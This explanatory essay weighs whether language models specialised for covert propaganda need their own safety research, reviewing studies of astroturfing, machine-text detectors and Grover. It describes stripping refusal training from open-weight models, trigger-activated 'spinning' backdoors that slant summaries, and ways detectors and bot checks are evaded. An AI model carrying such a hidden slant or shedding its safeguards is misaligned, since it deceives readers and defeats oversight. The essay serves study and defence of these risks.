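# Whether disinformation models need separate safety research from general language models

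## What a disinformation model is and when it would be a separate problem

A disinformation model is a language model that someone has trained, adapted or stripped of safeguards in a way that suits it to writing covert propaganda, such as fake local news or posts that simulate a crowd of supporters. "Specialised generator" is a more exact name, since much of what these models write need not be false. Most safety research on language models concerns general-purpose models, the kind behind chat assistants. It is disputed whether disinformation models carry risks that this research misses and therefore need their own detectors, evaluations and release rules.

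*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) drew on a workshop of thirty specialists in machine learning, disinformation and policy. It lists among its critical unknowns whether propagandists would gain more from models engineered for influence or from generic ones. A propagandist might adapt a small model cheaply, or train one on clicks and other signs of audience response. But GPT-3, a general model from OpenAI, could already write slanted news articles without any special training, and an operation that mostly needs many short posts may have little use for anything more advanced.

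A labour-cost calculation by the same authors shows that a model can save a propagandist money even if most of its posts are unusable. Suppose an operator can write L<sub>h</sub> posts an hour or review L<sub>r</sub> machine-written ones, and a share p of the machine's posts are usable. If running the model costs almost nothing, using it is cheaper whenever L<sub>r</sub>/L<sub>h</sub> > 1/p. If one post in five is usable, the operator only has to review more than five posts in the time it takes to write one. Specialising the model would raise p, and doubling p would halve the reviewing cost per usable post. This would save the propagandist money but would hardly create a new kind of danger.

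Evidence from outside the laboratory has not settled the dispute either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research survey by a large international group of experts, found documented attempts at influence but little systematic evidence that AI manipulation was widespread or worked better than human-written material.

### Models, fine-tuning and open weights

A language model estimates how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far. To write, it picks a likely word, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole document is the product of these steps:

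p(x₁, …, x<sub>N</sub>) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x<sub>N</sub> | x₁, …, x<sub>N−1</sub>)

Here x₁ is the first token (a word or part of a word) and the bar means "given". Some detectors use the same probabilities to judge whether a finished text looks like a model's output.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train a model on a huge and varied body of text, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, and it changes the model's style or behaviour at a fraction of that price. Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) found that several fine-tuning methods made a model produce significantly less propaganda.

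Access to a model's weights matters because further fine-tuning can undo what earlier fine-tuning added. When a company keeps a model on its own servers, it can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it privately and alter it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models, and developers cannot recall released copies. The report put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones, so a propagandist who wants privacy does not give up much quality.

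### Influence operations, disinformation and astroturfing

An influence operation is an organised, usually covert effort to change what a target public believes or does. Goldstein and colleagues define the term so that it applies whether or not the message is true, and whoever sends it. Some operations aim only to distract people rather than persuade them, filling their feeds with other material while an awkward story passes.

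Such operations spread propaganda, which is information designed to shape perceptions in the spreader's interest. The term disinformation is narrower and covers only false or misleading content spread with intent to deceive. The two often overlap in propaganda-style news, which is made to look like journalism. For example, Russian military intelligence ran a website called the Inside Syria Media Center under the bylines of invented reporters, and sympathetic publications reprinted its articles. Fact-checkers can at least check articles like these, because they make claims that may be false.

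Astroturfing, which means faking the appearance of widespread support or opposition, gives a fact-checker much less to check. Suppose one office posts five hundred comments against a new bypass, each under a different name. Every comment might be a reasonable opinion, sincere in tone, and what it says about the traffic might be true, so checking them one by one would find nothing false. *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) explains that the deception is the false impression of a crowd, which exploits people's tendency to go along with what others seem to think. It concludes that the usual methods of detecting disinformation do not work against astroturfing.

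Other scholars draw similar boundaries. Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2021), in *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation*, describe a strategy that uses websites, automated accounts and "sock puppets" (false identities that one person runs) to create a false impression of public support. They study pro-Russian comments. Alloing, Fournier and colleagues (2026), in *Astroturfing and Fake Authenticity*, distinguish whether the public is authentic from whether the organisation behind it is sincere, since a company or government may believe its message and still invent the people who deliver it.

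This affects what safety research should measure. An evaluation that counts false statements would pass a model that writes only plausible, harmless-looking opinions in five hundred different voices. For that kind of output, useful evidence includes whether a person or a machine wrote a post and which accounts posted it.

### Four sources of propaganda text

Propagandists can generate text with a model trained for the genre from the start. An early example of such a model is Grover, which Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues trained on news articles so that they could study fake ones (*Defending Against Neural Fake News*, 2019). This route takes the most work, and few propagandists would need it now that they can download capable general models.

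A second source is a general model that someone has fine-tuned for an ideology or a style. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment on ideology, in which researchers at a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist material. They examined each version's most distinctive words and whether the outputs clustered by ideology, and concluded that the fine-tuned models could write text consistent in substance with their training material. Dawkins and colleagues instead fine-tuned for style, using ordinary tweets on random topics, from which the models learned how people on the platform write. So a generator well suited to astroturfing may have had no propaganda in its fine-tuning data, which would make it hard for a regulator or a hosting site to recognise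 one by inspecting that data.

Safeguard-removed models are open-weight models that someone has altered so that they no longer refuse harmful requests. Their prose may be no different from the original's. Open-weight models are used in real disinformation operations. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026), for example, identifies Meta's Llama 3 family as the most likely source of articles on CopyCop, a pro-Russian network of news-style websites. But identifying the model family does not establish whether the operators had removed its safeguards, so CopyCop may not be an example of a safeguard-removed model.

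The last source is an ordinary assistant given instructions. Dawkins and colleagues compared their fine-tuned models with models they had not fine-tuned, including GPT-4o, which they gave a topic and a stance and told to write matching tweets. If text from this source is as useful to a propagandist as text from the others, the case for a separate field of research is weak.

In practice the sources overlap, because a single round of fine-tuning can both change a model's style and weaken its refusals. A specialised model also doesn't have to be private. Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, so OpenAI still ran the model and could in principle see its output.

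### Four tests

A specialised generator is a separate safety problem only if the specialisation adds to what the same people could do with a general model. Writers on AI policy call this kind of comparison marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the extent to which releasing a model raises risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. For disinformation models, the comparison consists of four tests, on detection, persuasion, refusal and intervention. The tests can give different results, and they support different remedies. For example, a generator that is no more persuasive than a chat assistant might still call for better detectors.

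**Does specialisation make text harder to detect?** A detector judges whether a machine wrote a text. Its accuracy is the share of test texts that it labels correctly. Guessing scores 50% on a balanced test, which has equal numbers of human-written and machine-written texts. A detector's false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly labels as machine-written. A detector can have high accuracy and still be wrong about most of the posts it flags. For example, one that catches 95% of machine-written posts and has a 5% false positive rate is 95% accurate on a balanced test. On a platform with 99,000 human posts and 1,000 machine-written ones, it would correctly flag 950 posts and wrongly flag 4,950.

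Conversely, a detector that misses most machine-written text can still be useful. When the Middlebury researchers used Grover as a detector, it failed to catch most of the text from their fine-tuned models, but it hardly ever mislabelled human writing. They reasoned that if it flagged even one or two per cent of a single network's output, that would be grounds for suspicion. This is a simple form of campaign-level detection, which uses patterns across accounts, sites, timing and repeated text rather than relying on any one post. Solaiman and colleagues expected such signals to stay central however good the text became, since better text does not hide how many accounts share an internet address.

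Detection also depends on what information the defender has. An off-the-shelf detector is one that the defender uses as supplied, without examples from the generator it faces. Many statistical detectors need word probabilities, ideally from the model that wrote the text. If the defender can't access that model, another must serve as the "measurement model". A propagandist who keeps a fine-tuned model private therefore denies the defender the best source of these probabilities. Yet Dawkins and colleagues stress that their main findings extend to every kind of text, because anyone can fine-tune a model for a particular style and many users of generative AI probably do so already. If text from a retailer's fine-tuned customer service model is as hard to detect as posts from a fake crowd, then the research gap concerns fine-tuned models in general, and the case for a separate field would have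 to rest on something specific to propaganda.

**Does it make text more persuasive?** The right comparison is with a general model's text on the same subject. Comparing a model with a human propagandist, or with no message, measures what language models can do but not the effect of specialising. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which persuasiveness rose by about 1.8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training compute, a gain that comes with general progress whether or not anyone intends it. The report also cites studies in which training a model on whether its readers were convinced made it more persuasive still, which would count as a gain from specialisation. Persuasion is an incomplete measure, because an operation that aims to distract can succeed without changing anyone's mind.

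**Does it supply something that general models refuse?** Removing a model's safeguards is useful only if the original model would have refused the request. It might well have refused to fabricate a story about a named politician. Astroturfing is harder for safeguards to catch, because a request for one casual post in favour of a policy looks just like an ordinary request for writing help. The harm comes from the number of posts and the false names on them, and neither may be apparent from the request. Where general models already comply, removing their refusals adds nothing, and research on general models has to address the weakness anyway.

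One test of whether disinformation models are a separate problem is whether they change the stage at which anyone can intervene. Goldstein and colleagues divide the path from model to audience into four stages: building the model, getting access to it, spreading its output, and influencing what readers believe. A company that runs its own assistant can intervene at the access stage by refusing requests or closing accounts. Once a propagandist runs the model on private machines, only the platforms that carry the text and the people who read it can still intervene. Before that, only the developer could have, when deciding what to train and whether to release it. But this is also true when a propagandist downloads a general open-weight model and changes nothing, so any study that applies this test has to separate the effect of specialising a model from the effect of having its weights.

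## The arguments for and against separate research

The question of whether specialised generators need their own research has three main answers. The first is that they do, because they are private, adapted to a target and do not refuse requests. The second is that the work belongs to general model safety, because any capable model can write propaganda and fine-tuning is routine. The third is that defenders should study campaigns rather than models.

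An early experiment gives some support to both sides. In 2021 Buchanan, Lohn and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tested GPT-3, which was not yet open to the public, on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation* found that GPT-3 excelled at writing varied short messages on a single theme with little human help. It rewrote news articles from a new viewpoint reasonably well, and it easily imitated the style of the QAnon conspiracy theory. Fine-tuning made its performance consistent on medium-length stories that had to fit a worldview. Messages aimed at particular groups, or meant to change people's minds, worked best when a person guided the model and picked from its output.

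So a general model could do most of the tasks, and specialising it helped with one. The study's main advice concerned infrastructure, such as fake social media accounts, rather than either kind of model. CSET recommended targeting that infrastructure instead of trying to establish who or what had written a text, because GPT-3's writing blended in so well with human writing.

### The case for separate detectors and evaluations

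The argument for separate research is that a detector or evaluation that works well on a chat assistant might fail on a model that only a propagandist controls. If the model runs privately, defenders can't collect samples of its output whenever they like. If someone has adapted it to a target audience, its text may differ from the text used to train existing detectors. And if it never refuses, tests of how often models decline harmful requests are irrelevant to it.

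These premises are not equally strong. Any downloaded model offers the same privacy, and in one experiment described below, unmodified models never refused this sort of work. The case for separate research therefore depends mostly on adaptation. Dawkins and colleagues tried to measure whether adaptation defeats existing detectors on short posts.

The argument for separate research would be stronger if propagandists were investing in their own models. Goldstein and colleagues thought a determined state might do this, although it would need computing power, engineers and data on how audiences respond. They also pointed out that advertising and marketing firms have commercial reasons to train models on similar data, and could unintentionally supply the know-how.

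There is some evidence of demand for AI propaganda tools. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) described leaked documents suggesting that GoLaxy, a Chinese company, was using generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. *Pentagon Document* (Biddle, 2025) reported that the United States was interested in acquiring machine-learning technology for overseas propaganda campaigns. But a company can build a propaganda tool around an ordinary language model, so neither report shows that anyone needed a specialised model.

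### The case for general model safety

One argument against separate research is that propagandists already use general models. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) reported that Iranian state propagandists had used Claude, Anthropic's general assistant, to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns, and that a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, had used it to mass-produce articles. These cases contradict an older view that covert operators would avoid commercial services for fear of discovery. But they don't show that propagandists usually choose general models, because a company can catch only the people who use its own service.

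Fine-tuning is also too common to define a special class of model. Lohn recalled in Breaking Defense's *Researchers Warn Of ‘Dangerous’ Artificial Intelligence-Generated Disinformation At Scale* that the CSET team needed only a fairly small dataset and half an hour of training to make a GPT model write like the *New York Times*. If so many people can make a specialised generator this easily, safety researchers should expect altered copies of every open-weight model, tuned for many tasks besides propaganda.

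Goldstein and colleagues also raised the possibility that the ability to persuade someone over a long conversation emerges simply because developers train larger models. This would favour general research, because many AI projects would then carry a high risk whatever their makers intended, and it would make little sense to limit propaganda tests to models built for propaganda.

The weak point is the claim that any capable model can do the work, because some models may do it better than others. CSET's finding about consistency suggests that specialisation can help. Developers also usually test a model in the form they will release, so their testing misses a propagandist's private copy unless researchers deliberately make and test similar copies. If general safety researchers don't do this, there is a real gap in the testing. If they do, their disagreement with people who want a separate field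 is mostly about who does the work.

Goldstein and colleagues recount an incident that shows why some people find the argument over separate research beside the point. A researcher fine-tuned a publicly available model on posts from the forum 4chan, then had it post there automatically more than 30,000 times in three days. Several AI researchers wrote an open letter condemning the deployment and complained that their field had no shared norms for such deployments. The fine-tuning was unremarkable, but the episode was a problem because the model posted so many times on a forum whose users had not agreed to take part.

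### The case for studying campaigns

Goldstein and colleagues sort the effects of language models on influence operations into actors, behaviour and content, categories they took from the disinformation researcher Camille François. Actors are the people who run campaigns. Cheaper text may bring in more of them and may give an advantage to firms that sell propaganda as a service. Behaviour means the tactics they use. Campaigns become easier to scale, testing messages across several platforms gets cheaper, and operators can try new methods such as one-to-one chatbots. Content is the text itself, which language models may make more convincing when the propagandist doesn't know the target's language or culture well.

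The main reason to study whole campaigns rather than single texts is that researchers can then examine behaviour as well as content, and can sometimes identify the actors. A detector that processes one text at a time can use only the content.

However, researchers have often relied on careless writing to expose campaigns. An editor began to investigate the Inside Syria Media Center, the Russian front described earlier, after its invented reporters plagiarised one another. In 2017 companies sent the US Federal Communications Commission millions of comments about internet regulation under real customers' names, using a standard text with synonyms swapped in. A language model can write each article or comment afresh, which removes this kind of evidence. So campaign researchers can't ignore what generators do, even if they never identify a particular model.

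Goldstein and colleagues also assess defences at the four stages described earlier. They ask whether each defence is technically possible, whether the necessary institutions would cooperate, what harm it might do and how much it would achieve.

| Stage | Possible defence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Building the model | Developers train models to leave detectable traces in their text | Propagandists can switch to a model without the traces |
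| Getting access | Companies vet users and restrict what they can do | It fails if other companies are lax or public models are good enough |
| Spreading the text | Platforms and AI companies share information about suspicious posts | It misses encrypted channels and platforms that won't cooperate |
| Forming beliefs | Schools and other institutions teach people to judge sources | It may make people distrust genuine material |

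Most defences at the first two stages don't work against a private generator, and restrictions by one country's companies may lead propagandists to use models from other countries. *How AI-Driven Influence Operations Attack Ukraine* (Vlahčević Lisinski, 2026) describes Russia using Chinese AI to spread lies about the war. At the later stages, which model wrote the text matters much less. Goldstein and colleagues thought the best ways to slow the spread of machine-written propaganda might be those that work against all propaganda.

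Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor generalised this argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), which holds that defences against misuse must lie mainly outside models. They allow exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Most propaganda is not an exception, since the same comment about a bypass is harmless when a real resident posts it. Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some measures belong in the model and that blanket rules either way are unhelpful. His view seems right for disinformation, since refusals can stop some fabricated stories but very little astroturfing.

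Research on disinformation campaigns doesn't have to start with a model. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Jackson and Hendrix (2026) discuss a Clemson University study of Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that spread fabricated stories about the Ukrainian president. The researchers didn't need to know how the stories were written, because they measured whether the campaign changed what people talked about by following the stories through social media and into Google searches.

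Yet a defence that depends on disrupting campaigns works only if institutions are willing to act on what such research finds. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) describes American enforcement as case by case and argues that it leaves the infrastructure of influence operations largely untouched. Jackson and Hendrix add that the US government may have dismantled much of its capacity to monitor these operations.

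### An experiment with small models

Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, tried to support the case for campaign research with an experiment. He used four general models small enough to run on ordinary computers, without specialising any of them. Three were open-weight models from Alibaba, Google and Mistral, with 24 to 30 billion parameters. The fourth was Gemini Nano, which Google builds into its Chrome browser.

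Olejnik wrote eight personas, each with an ideology between far left and far right, a communication style, a tone and an attitude such as agreement or scepticism. Each model played every persona in 180 discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. In one condition, the model answered the opening post. In the other, it answered the comment that the original poster had picked as the most convincing, so it had to deal with a counter-argument. The four models produced 11,520 replies in total.

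No people scored them. The Alibaba model, which was also one of the four writers, rated each reply from 1 to 5 on how well its style, tone and political stance matched the persona, and the average of the three ratings was the reply's "persona fidelity". A separate score measured how closely the reply kept to the persona's ideology:

ideological adherence = 0.6 × match + 0.3 × intensity + 0.1 × marker

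Match and intensity each run from 1 to 5. The marker is 1 if the reply contains language typical of the ideology and 0 if it doesn't, so the score ranges from 0.9 to 4.6.

All four models stayed in character, with average fidelity between about 4.1 and 4.4 when the judge saw only the persona and the reply. Average adherence was 3.39–3.75 for replies to opening posts and 3.88–4.05 for replies to counter-arguments. For the far-left and far-right personas, the share of replies that counted as extreme rose from 42–64% to 69–85%, depending on the model. The judge recorded no refusals.

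Olejnik's central finding is that behaviour depends more on the persona than on the model. Differences between models accounted for at most about 5% of the variation in average fidelity and adherence scores, while scores differed much more between personas. When the judge could also see the surrounding discussion, fidelity rose by up to 0.47 points for an empathetic moderate and fell by up to 0.59 for a sarcastic right-winger.

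Olejnik concludes from this that restricting access to particular models may not achieve much, because a propagandist can replace one small model with another. Olejnik argues that defenders should instead look for suspicious behaviour in conversations and disrupt the account farms, scheduling tools and proxy networks that campaigns need. The personas in the paper were so consistent across topics that Olejnik also proposes looking for "excessive" consistency, which might reveal that a machine runs an account.

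The first half of this conclusion has reasonable support. If four unmodified models will all argue politics in character without refusing, guarding any one of them won't stop much astroturfing. But the finding about personas depends on which personas and models Olejnik chose. The personas spanned the political spectrum, while the models were all recent general-purpose systems. The experiment included no fine-tuned generator, so it can't show whether specialisation would have added anything. Even among these models, the choice of model sometimes mattered. When one far-right persona answered counter-arguments, 37% of its replies were extreme with the Alibaba model and 67% with Google's larger one.

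The automatic scoring is less of a concern because the judge gave its own replies the lowest fidelity scores of the four, so it was not simply favouring them. However, nobody tested whether human readers would recognise the same personas.

The proposal about detection is much weaker, because the experiment included no human writers for comparison. Many people also repeat the same opinions in the same style in every argument. Olejnik cites research by Kovač and colleagues which found that most models expressed values less consistently than humans do. If that holds for political posts, a detector based on unusual consistency would flag committed human partisans.

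A platform would also lack the information given to Olejnik's judge, which was told which persona each reply was supposed to match. The judge scored short, separate replies rather than an account's history. An operator who learned that consistency was suspicious could tell the model to be less consistent. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* reports that pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X are already adapting to behave more like humans and avoid bot detection. The company also says its own classifiers can identify such accounts with high confidence. This is a contractor's description of its own method, but it at least concerns real accounts. Olejnik acknowledges studying only short replies on a single English-language forum, and calls the study's policy points "projections".

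### Models with a hidden slant

Looking for fake accounts would not help if real people were spreading propaganda without knowing it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) showed how this could happen in *Spinning Language Models*, where they trained models to slant their output only when a chosen name, the "trigger", appears in the input. A news summariser might work normally on almost every article but produce flattering summaries of any that mention a certain politician. The summaries remain plausible because the model favours the flattering ones among many acceptable summaries.

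In one test, a sentiment classifier rated 41% of an ordinary model's summaries as positive. It rated 66% of the slanted model's summaries as positive when the trigger was present and 41% when it was absent. On articles containing the trigger, a standard measure of overlap with human-written summaries fell only from 41.7 to 40.2, so a routine quality check could easily miss the change.

A propagandist could use a slanted model directly, or publish it for others to build on. A newspaper or software company might then adopt it in good faith and pass the slant on to its readers. Further training on clean data weakened the slant. In the researchers' tests, a slanted summariser produced positive summaries only 3.6 percentage points more often than an ordinary one after this training.

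Here the specialisation is in the model itself. No instruction reveals it, and the accounts that share the output may belong to honest people, so this case is a good counterexample to the view that defenders should study only campaigns. Whether it supports a separate field is less clear, because a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on is a "backdoor", and researchers in machine-learning security already study many kinds of backdoors.

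The proposed defence needs no access to the model's weights. The defender inserts a list of candidate names, one at a time, into a set of test articles and measures how much each name changes the output. A name is suspicious if its average effect, x, is far above the median effect, M, of all the names on the list:

(x − M) / (1.4826 × MAD) > 2.24

MAD is the median distance of the names' effects from M, and the factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried this test on three slanted models with a list of 40 company names, and it picked out the trigger, "Twitter". An attacker could train a model to evade the test, but in their experiments doing so also weakened the slant.

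However, the defender has to guess which names to try. A list of large companies would probably miss a model slanted towards a city council candidate, and each extra name means running the whole set of test articles again. The researchers also did not determine whether slanted summaries would change readers' beliefs.

Propagandists may have an easier way to reach unwitting users. In *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), Jessica Brandt describes how Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from a Russia-linked fake video about a US Senate candidate. The propagandists apparently only had to put the story where the tools would find it, and inserting names into test articles would not have caught that.

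## Experiments on detecting machine-written news

Researchers who test detectors usually ignore whether a text is slanted and ask only whether a machine wrote it. News articles should be a fairly easy case, because they are long enough to give a detector plenty of evidence. If specialised generators defeat detectors even on news articles, that would be a good reason to study those generators separately.

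### How detectors work

Some detectors are language models fine-tuned on labelled examples to classify text as human-written or machine-written. Their performance depends heavily on those examples. *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026), an account of the commercial detector of that name, describes a collection of scientific papers in which a human-written example was all in lower case with stray spaces, while a machine-written one had normal capitals. A classifier trained on such data could score well from capitalization alone, and would then fail on ordinary text.

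Other detectors need no labelled examples. They rely on the fact that a language model tends to pick words it considers likely, while people are less predictable. The usual measure is perplexity, which is low when a measurement model finds the text unsurprising:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p<sub>N</sub>)<sup>−1/N</sup>

Each p is the probability that the measurement model gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose a generator writes four words to which it gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.25. Their product is 0.04, so the perplexity is about 2.2, as if the model had been choosing between roughly two equally likely words each time. A defender who can't access the generator has to use another model, which might give the same words probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.05. The product is then 0.0004 and the perplexity about 7.1. A detector that labels anything below 5 as machine-written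 would catch this text with the generator's probabilities but miss the same text with the other model's. Fine-tuning a generator in private could create this kind of gap.

Perplexity is also unreliable because a text can be surprising for reasons unrelated to whether a person or a machine wrote it. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild et al., 2024) gives the example of asking a chatbot for a few sentences about a capybara astrophysicist. Any reply will contain words that rarely appear together, so a detector given only the reply, and not the prompt, measures high perplexity and labels the text human.

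Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for odd subjects by using two similar models. It compares the text's perplexity under one model with a "cross-perplexity", which measures how surprising one model's predictions are to the other:

Binoculars score = log perplexity / log cross-perplexity

An odd subject raises both numbers in the Binoculars ratio, but a person's word choices are usually more surprising than a model's would have been in the same place, so human text has a higher ratio. GPT-4's passage about the capybara had a log perplexity of 2.20, well above the average for both human and machine text, but its Binoculars score was 0.73, and the detector labels anything below about 0.90 as machine-written. In tests that included news articles, Binoculars detected over 90% of ChatGPT's texts with a false positive rate of 0.01%, without training on ChatGPT's output.

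Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, use a different correction. Their detector compares each word with the alternatives that a model might have chosen in its place:

score = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

Here p(x) is the probability of the actual text, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the alternatives' log probabilities. For a single word, suppose the model gives "rose" a probability of 0.5, "fell" 0.3 and "stalled" 0.2. Then μ is −1.03 and σ is 0.36. The score is about 0.9 if the text has "rose" and about −1.6 if it has "stalled". Bao and colleagues found that machine-written passages typically scored around 3 and human-written ones around 0.

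Bao and colleagues also measured how much worse detection gets without access to the generator. They used the AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen machine-written text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, so guessing scores 0.5. Averaged over five older general models, the AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.989 when the detector used the generator itself to 0.968 when it used substitute models. Bao and colleagues reason that language models share characteristic features because they all learn from huge collections of human writing. Fine-tuning a generator for a particular style is a way to test whether it still shares those features.

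### Grover

Zellers and colleagues built Grover, a news generator, to study this kind of model before propagandists had one. They published their results in 2019, when language models were far weaker than they are now.

"Defending Against Neural Fake News" treats fake news as a contest between an adversary and a verifier. The adversary wants stories that are viral or persuasive and that look real to both readers and the verifier. The verifier must label each story as real or fake. It has unlimited real news to learn from but only a few fake stories from any one adversary, because a platform obtains examples when it blocks an account and has almost none from new accounts. A verifier faces the same shortage of examples with a specialised generator.

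An ordinary language model of the time continued whatever text it received, which gave an adversary little control. Grover instead treats an article as five fields: the website's domain, the date, the authors, the headline and the body. It learns their joint probability,

p(domain, date, authors, headline, body),

and during training it practises predicting some of the fields from the others. A user can therefore supply a newspaper's web address, a date and a headline claiming a link between vaccines and autism, and Grover will write an article to match. It can then invent an author and write a better headline for the finished article.

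Specialising helped Grover to model news. On articles published after its training data ended, its perplexity was more than five points lower than that of GPT-2 models of the same size. Zellers and colleagues suggest this may be because GPT-2 had also learned from text that wasn't news. Supplying each article's domain, date, authors and headline lowered Grover's perplexity by a further 0.6 to 0.9 points.

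The researchers paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to rate 100 articles of each of four kinds: human-written news, human-written propaganda, and Grover's versions of each. Three people rated each article. Grover's news scored lower than human-written news, but when Grover rewrote propaganda, its average trustworthiness rating rose from 2.19 to 2.42 out of 3, a statistically significant difference.

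This result can't show that Grover's specialisation was what impressed the raters, because the study didn't include propaganda rewritten by a general model. The raters judged whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, which is mainly a question of style, and much of the human propaganda may simply have been badly written. Grover's versions also matched their headlines, dates and authors slightly less well, averaging 2.64 out of 3 against 2.85 for the originals.

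More recent evidence suggests that a general model would do as well. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people on news text from six language models and from human writers. Participants couldn't reliably tell machine-written text from human-written text, even when it came from small open-weight models. People who said they had relevant expertise did better.

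### Why Grover was best at catching Grover

Zellers and colleagues then tested several detectors on text from the largest version of Grover. They trained each detector on 5,000 of Grover's articles and 5,000 human-written ones, and tested it on 8,000 more, half from each source. Grover itself, adapted to label articles rather than write them, was 92% accurate. The next best detector, Google's language model BERT, was 73% accurate.

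These figures are the main evidence that defenders need the propagandist's own model, or one very like it. However, the Grover detector was also several times larger than BERT. A version of Grover about the same size as BERT was 81% accurate, so about eight points of the 19-point gap came from using the same kind of model as the generator, and the other eleven came from using a bigger one. When the detector was larger than the generator, Grover's accuracy was over 98%.

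The Grover detector also started from a copy of the generator saved slightly earlier in the same training run, so the two models were nearly identical. A real defender could not expect this advantage, and one who trained a separate news model from scratch might do less well.

The detector's accuracy also depended on its training examples. With only a handful of articles from the largest Grover, it was about 50%, no better than guessing. When the researchers added thousands of articles from a smaller Grover, between 16 and 256 examples from the largest were enough for about 78% accuracy. This is more encouraging for defenders than the twin experiment, because it suggests that they can prepare for a private generator by building a weaker imitation of it.

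Zellers and colleagues traced Grover's success to two kinds of accidental trace in its text. The first comes from "exposure bias". During training, a language model predicts the next word in text written by people, but when it generates an article, it continues its own words, including its mistakes. The article therefore drifts further from normal writing as it gets longer.

Developers reduce this drift by stopping the model from choosing very unlikely words, but this leaves the second artefact, because people sometimes do use unlikely words. Suppose that one word in twenty of a human article falls among the choices that the generator has ruled out. If each word is independent, the chance that 100 words of human text contain no such word is 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6%, whereas a machine-written article never contains one. A detector can use this gap only if it can roughly predict which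 words the generator would have considered unlikely, and Grover does this best for its own text. The researchers thought that BERT did worse because it models language differently and so couldn't detect where the generator's choices had been cut off.

If this explanation is right, the problem would apply to any private model, because each would have its own set of unlikely words, whatever its owner used it for. The researchers concluded that keeping strong generators secret would leave defenders worse off, and released Grover, a decision discussed later.

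### Fine-tuned models and the network argument

After training on its own articles, Grover also identified news written by the largest GPT-2, a general model, with 96% accuracy. But it missed most of the text from the versions of GPT-2 that the Middlebury researchers had fine-tuned on extremist writing.

The sample was small, and Grover had learned to detect machine-written news, whereas the test texts were extremist tracts. It might have missed such tracts even if GPT-2 had written them without fine-tuning. The experiment therefore shows that an off-the-shelf news detector can fail on specialised propaganda, but not how much of the failure fine-tuning caused.

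The Middlebury researchers argue that weak detection can still expose a network. Suppose an investigator has 1,000 machine-written posts from accounts that seem to be working together. A detector that catches only 2% of machine-written posts would flag 20 of them. If its false positive rate is 0.1%, it would flag about one in 1,000 human posts. The detector would miss 980 of the investigator's posts, but 20 flags would be almost impossible by chance if humans had written them.

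The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The investigator has already grouped the accounts using other evidence, such as shared internet addresses. The detector can't do this.
- A machine wrote all the posts. If people wrote half of them, the expected number of flags falls to between 10 and 11, which would still be suspicious.
- The false positive rate applies to this kind of writing. At a rate of 2%, an innocent group would also produce 20 flags, and the test would be useless.
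- Errors are independent. If a real residents' association gives its members a template letter and the detector gets the template wrong, it may flag hundreds of genuine letters at once.

Searching many groups for networks also turns up more coincidences. If a platform checked 100,000 innocent groups of 1,000 posts each, it should expect about 370 to have at least five flags by chance, but probably none to have ten. A platform could therefore use this method on a large scale, but it would need more flags per group than an investigator who already suspects one group.

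The false positive rate is the assumption that needs the most evidence. To be reasonably confident that it is no higher than 0.1%, researchers need to test about 3,000 human texts without a false positive. *Echoes of Automation* (2025) tested three detectors on about 17,000 *Washington Post* articles from 2012 to 2017, before GPT models were publicly available. Binoculars wrongly flagged 0.04% of them, GPTZero 0.12% and Fast-DetectGPT almost 3%.

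With either of the first two detectors, 20 flags in 1,000 articles would be strong evidence that a news site publishes machine-written articles. Fast-DetectGPT, at the threshold used in the study, would flag about 30 in 1,000 even at a newspaper whose articles were all written by people. The detectors may make more mistakes on a small local paper, or a site whose writers work in a second language, than on the *Washington Post*, which has professional editors and a consistent style.

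### Detecting a machine is different from detecting a lie

Even a perfect detector of machine authorship wouldn't identify disinformation if honest writers used the same models. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, tested whether style alone could distinguish true machine-written text from false. Earlier researchers had some success detecting human lies this way, because people's language changes when they deceive. But a language model writes true and false statements in much the same way.

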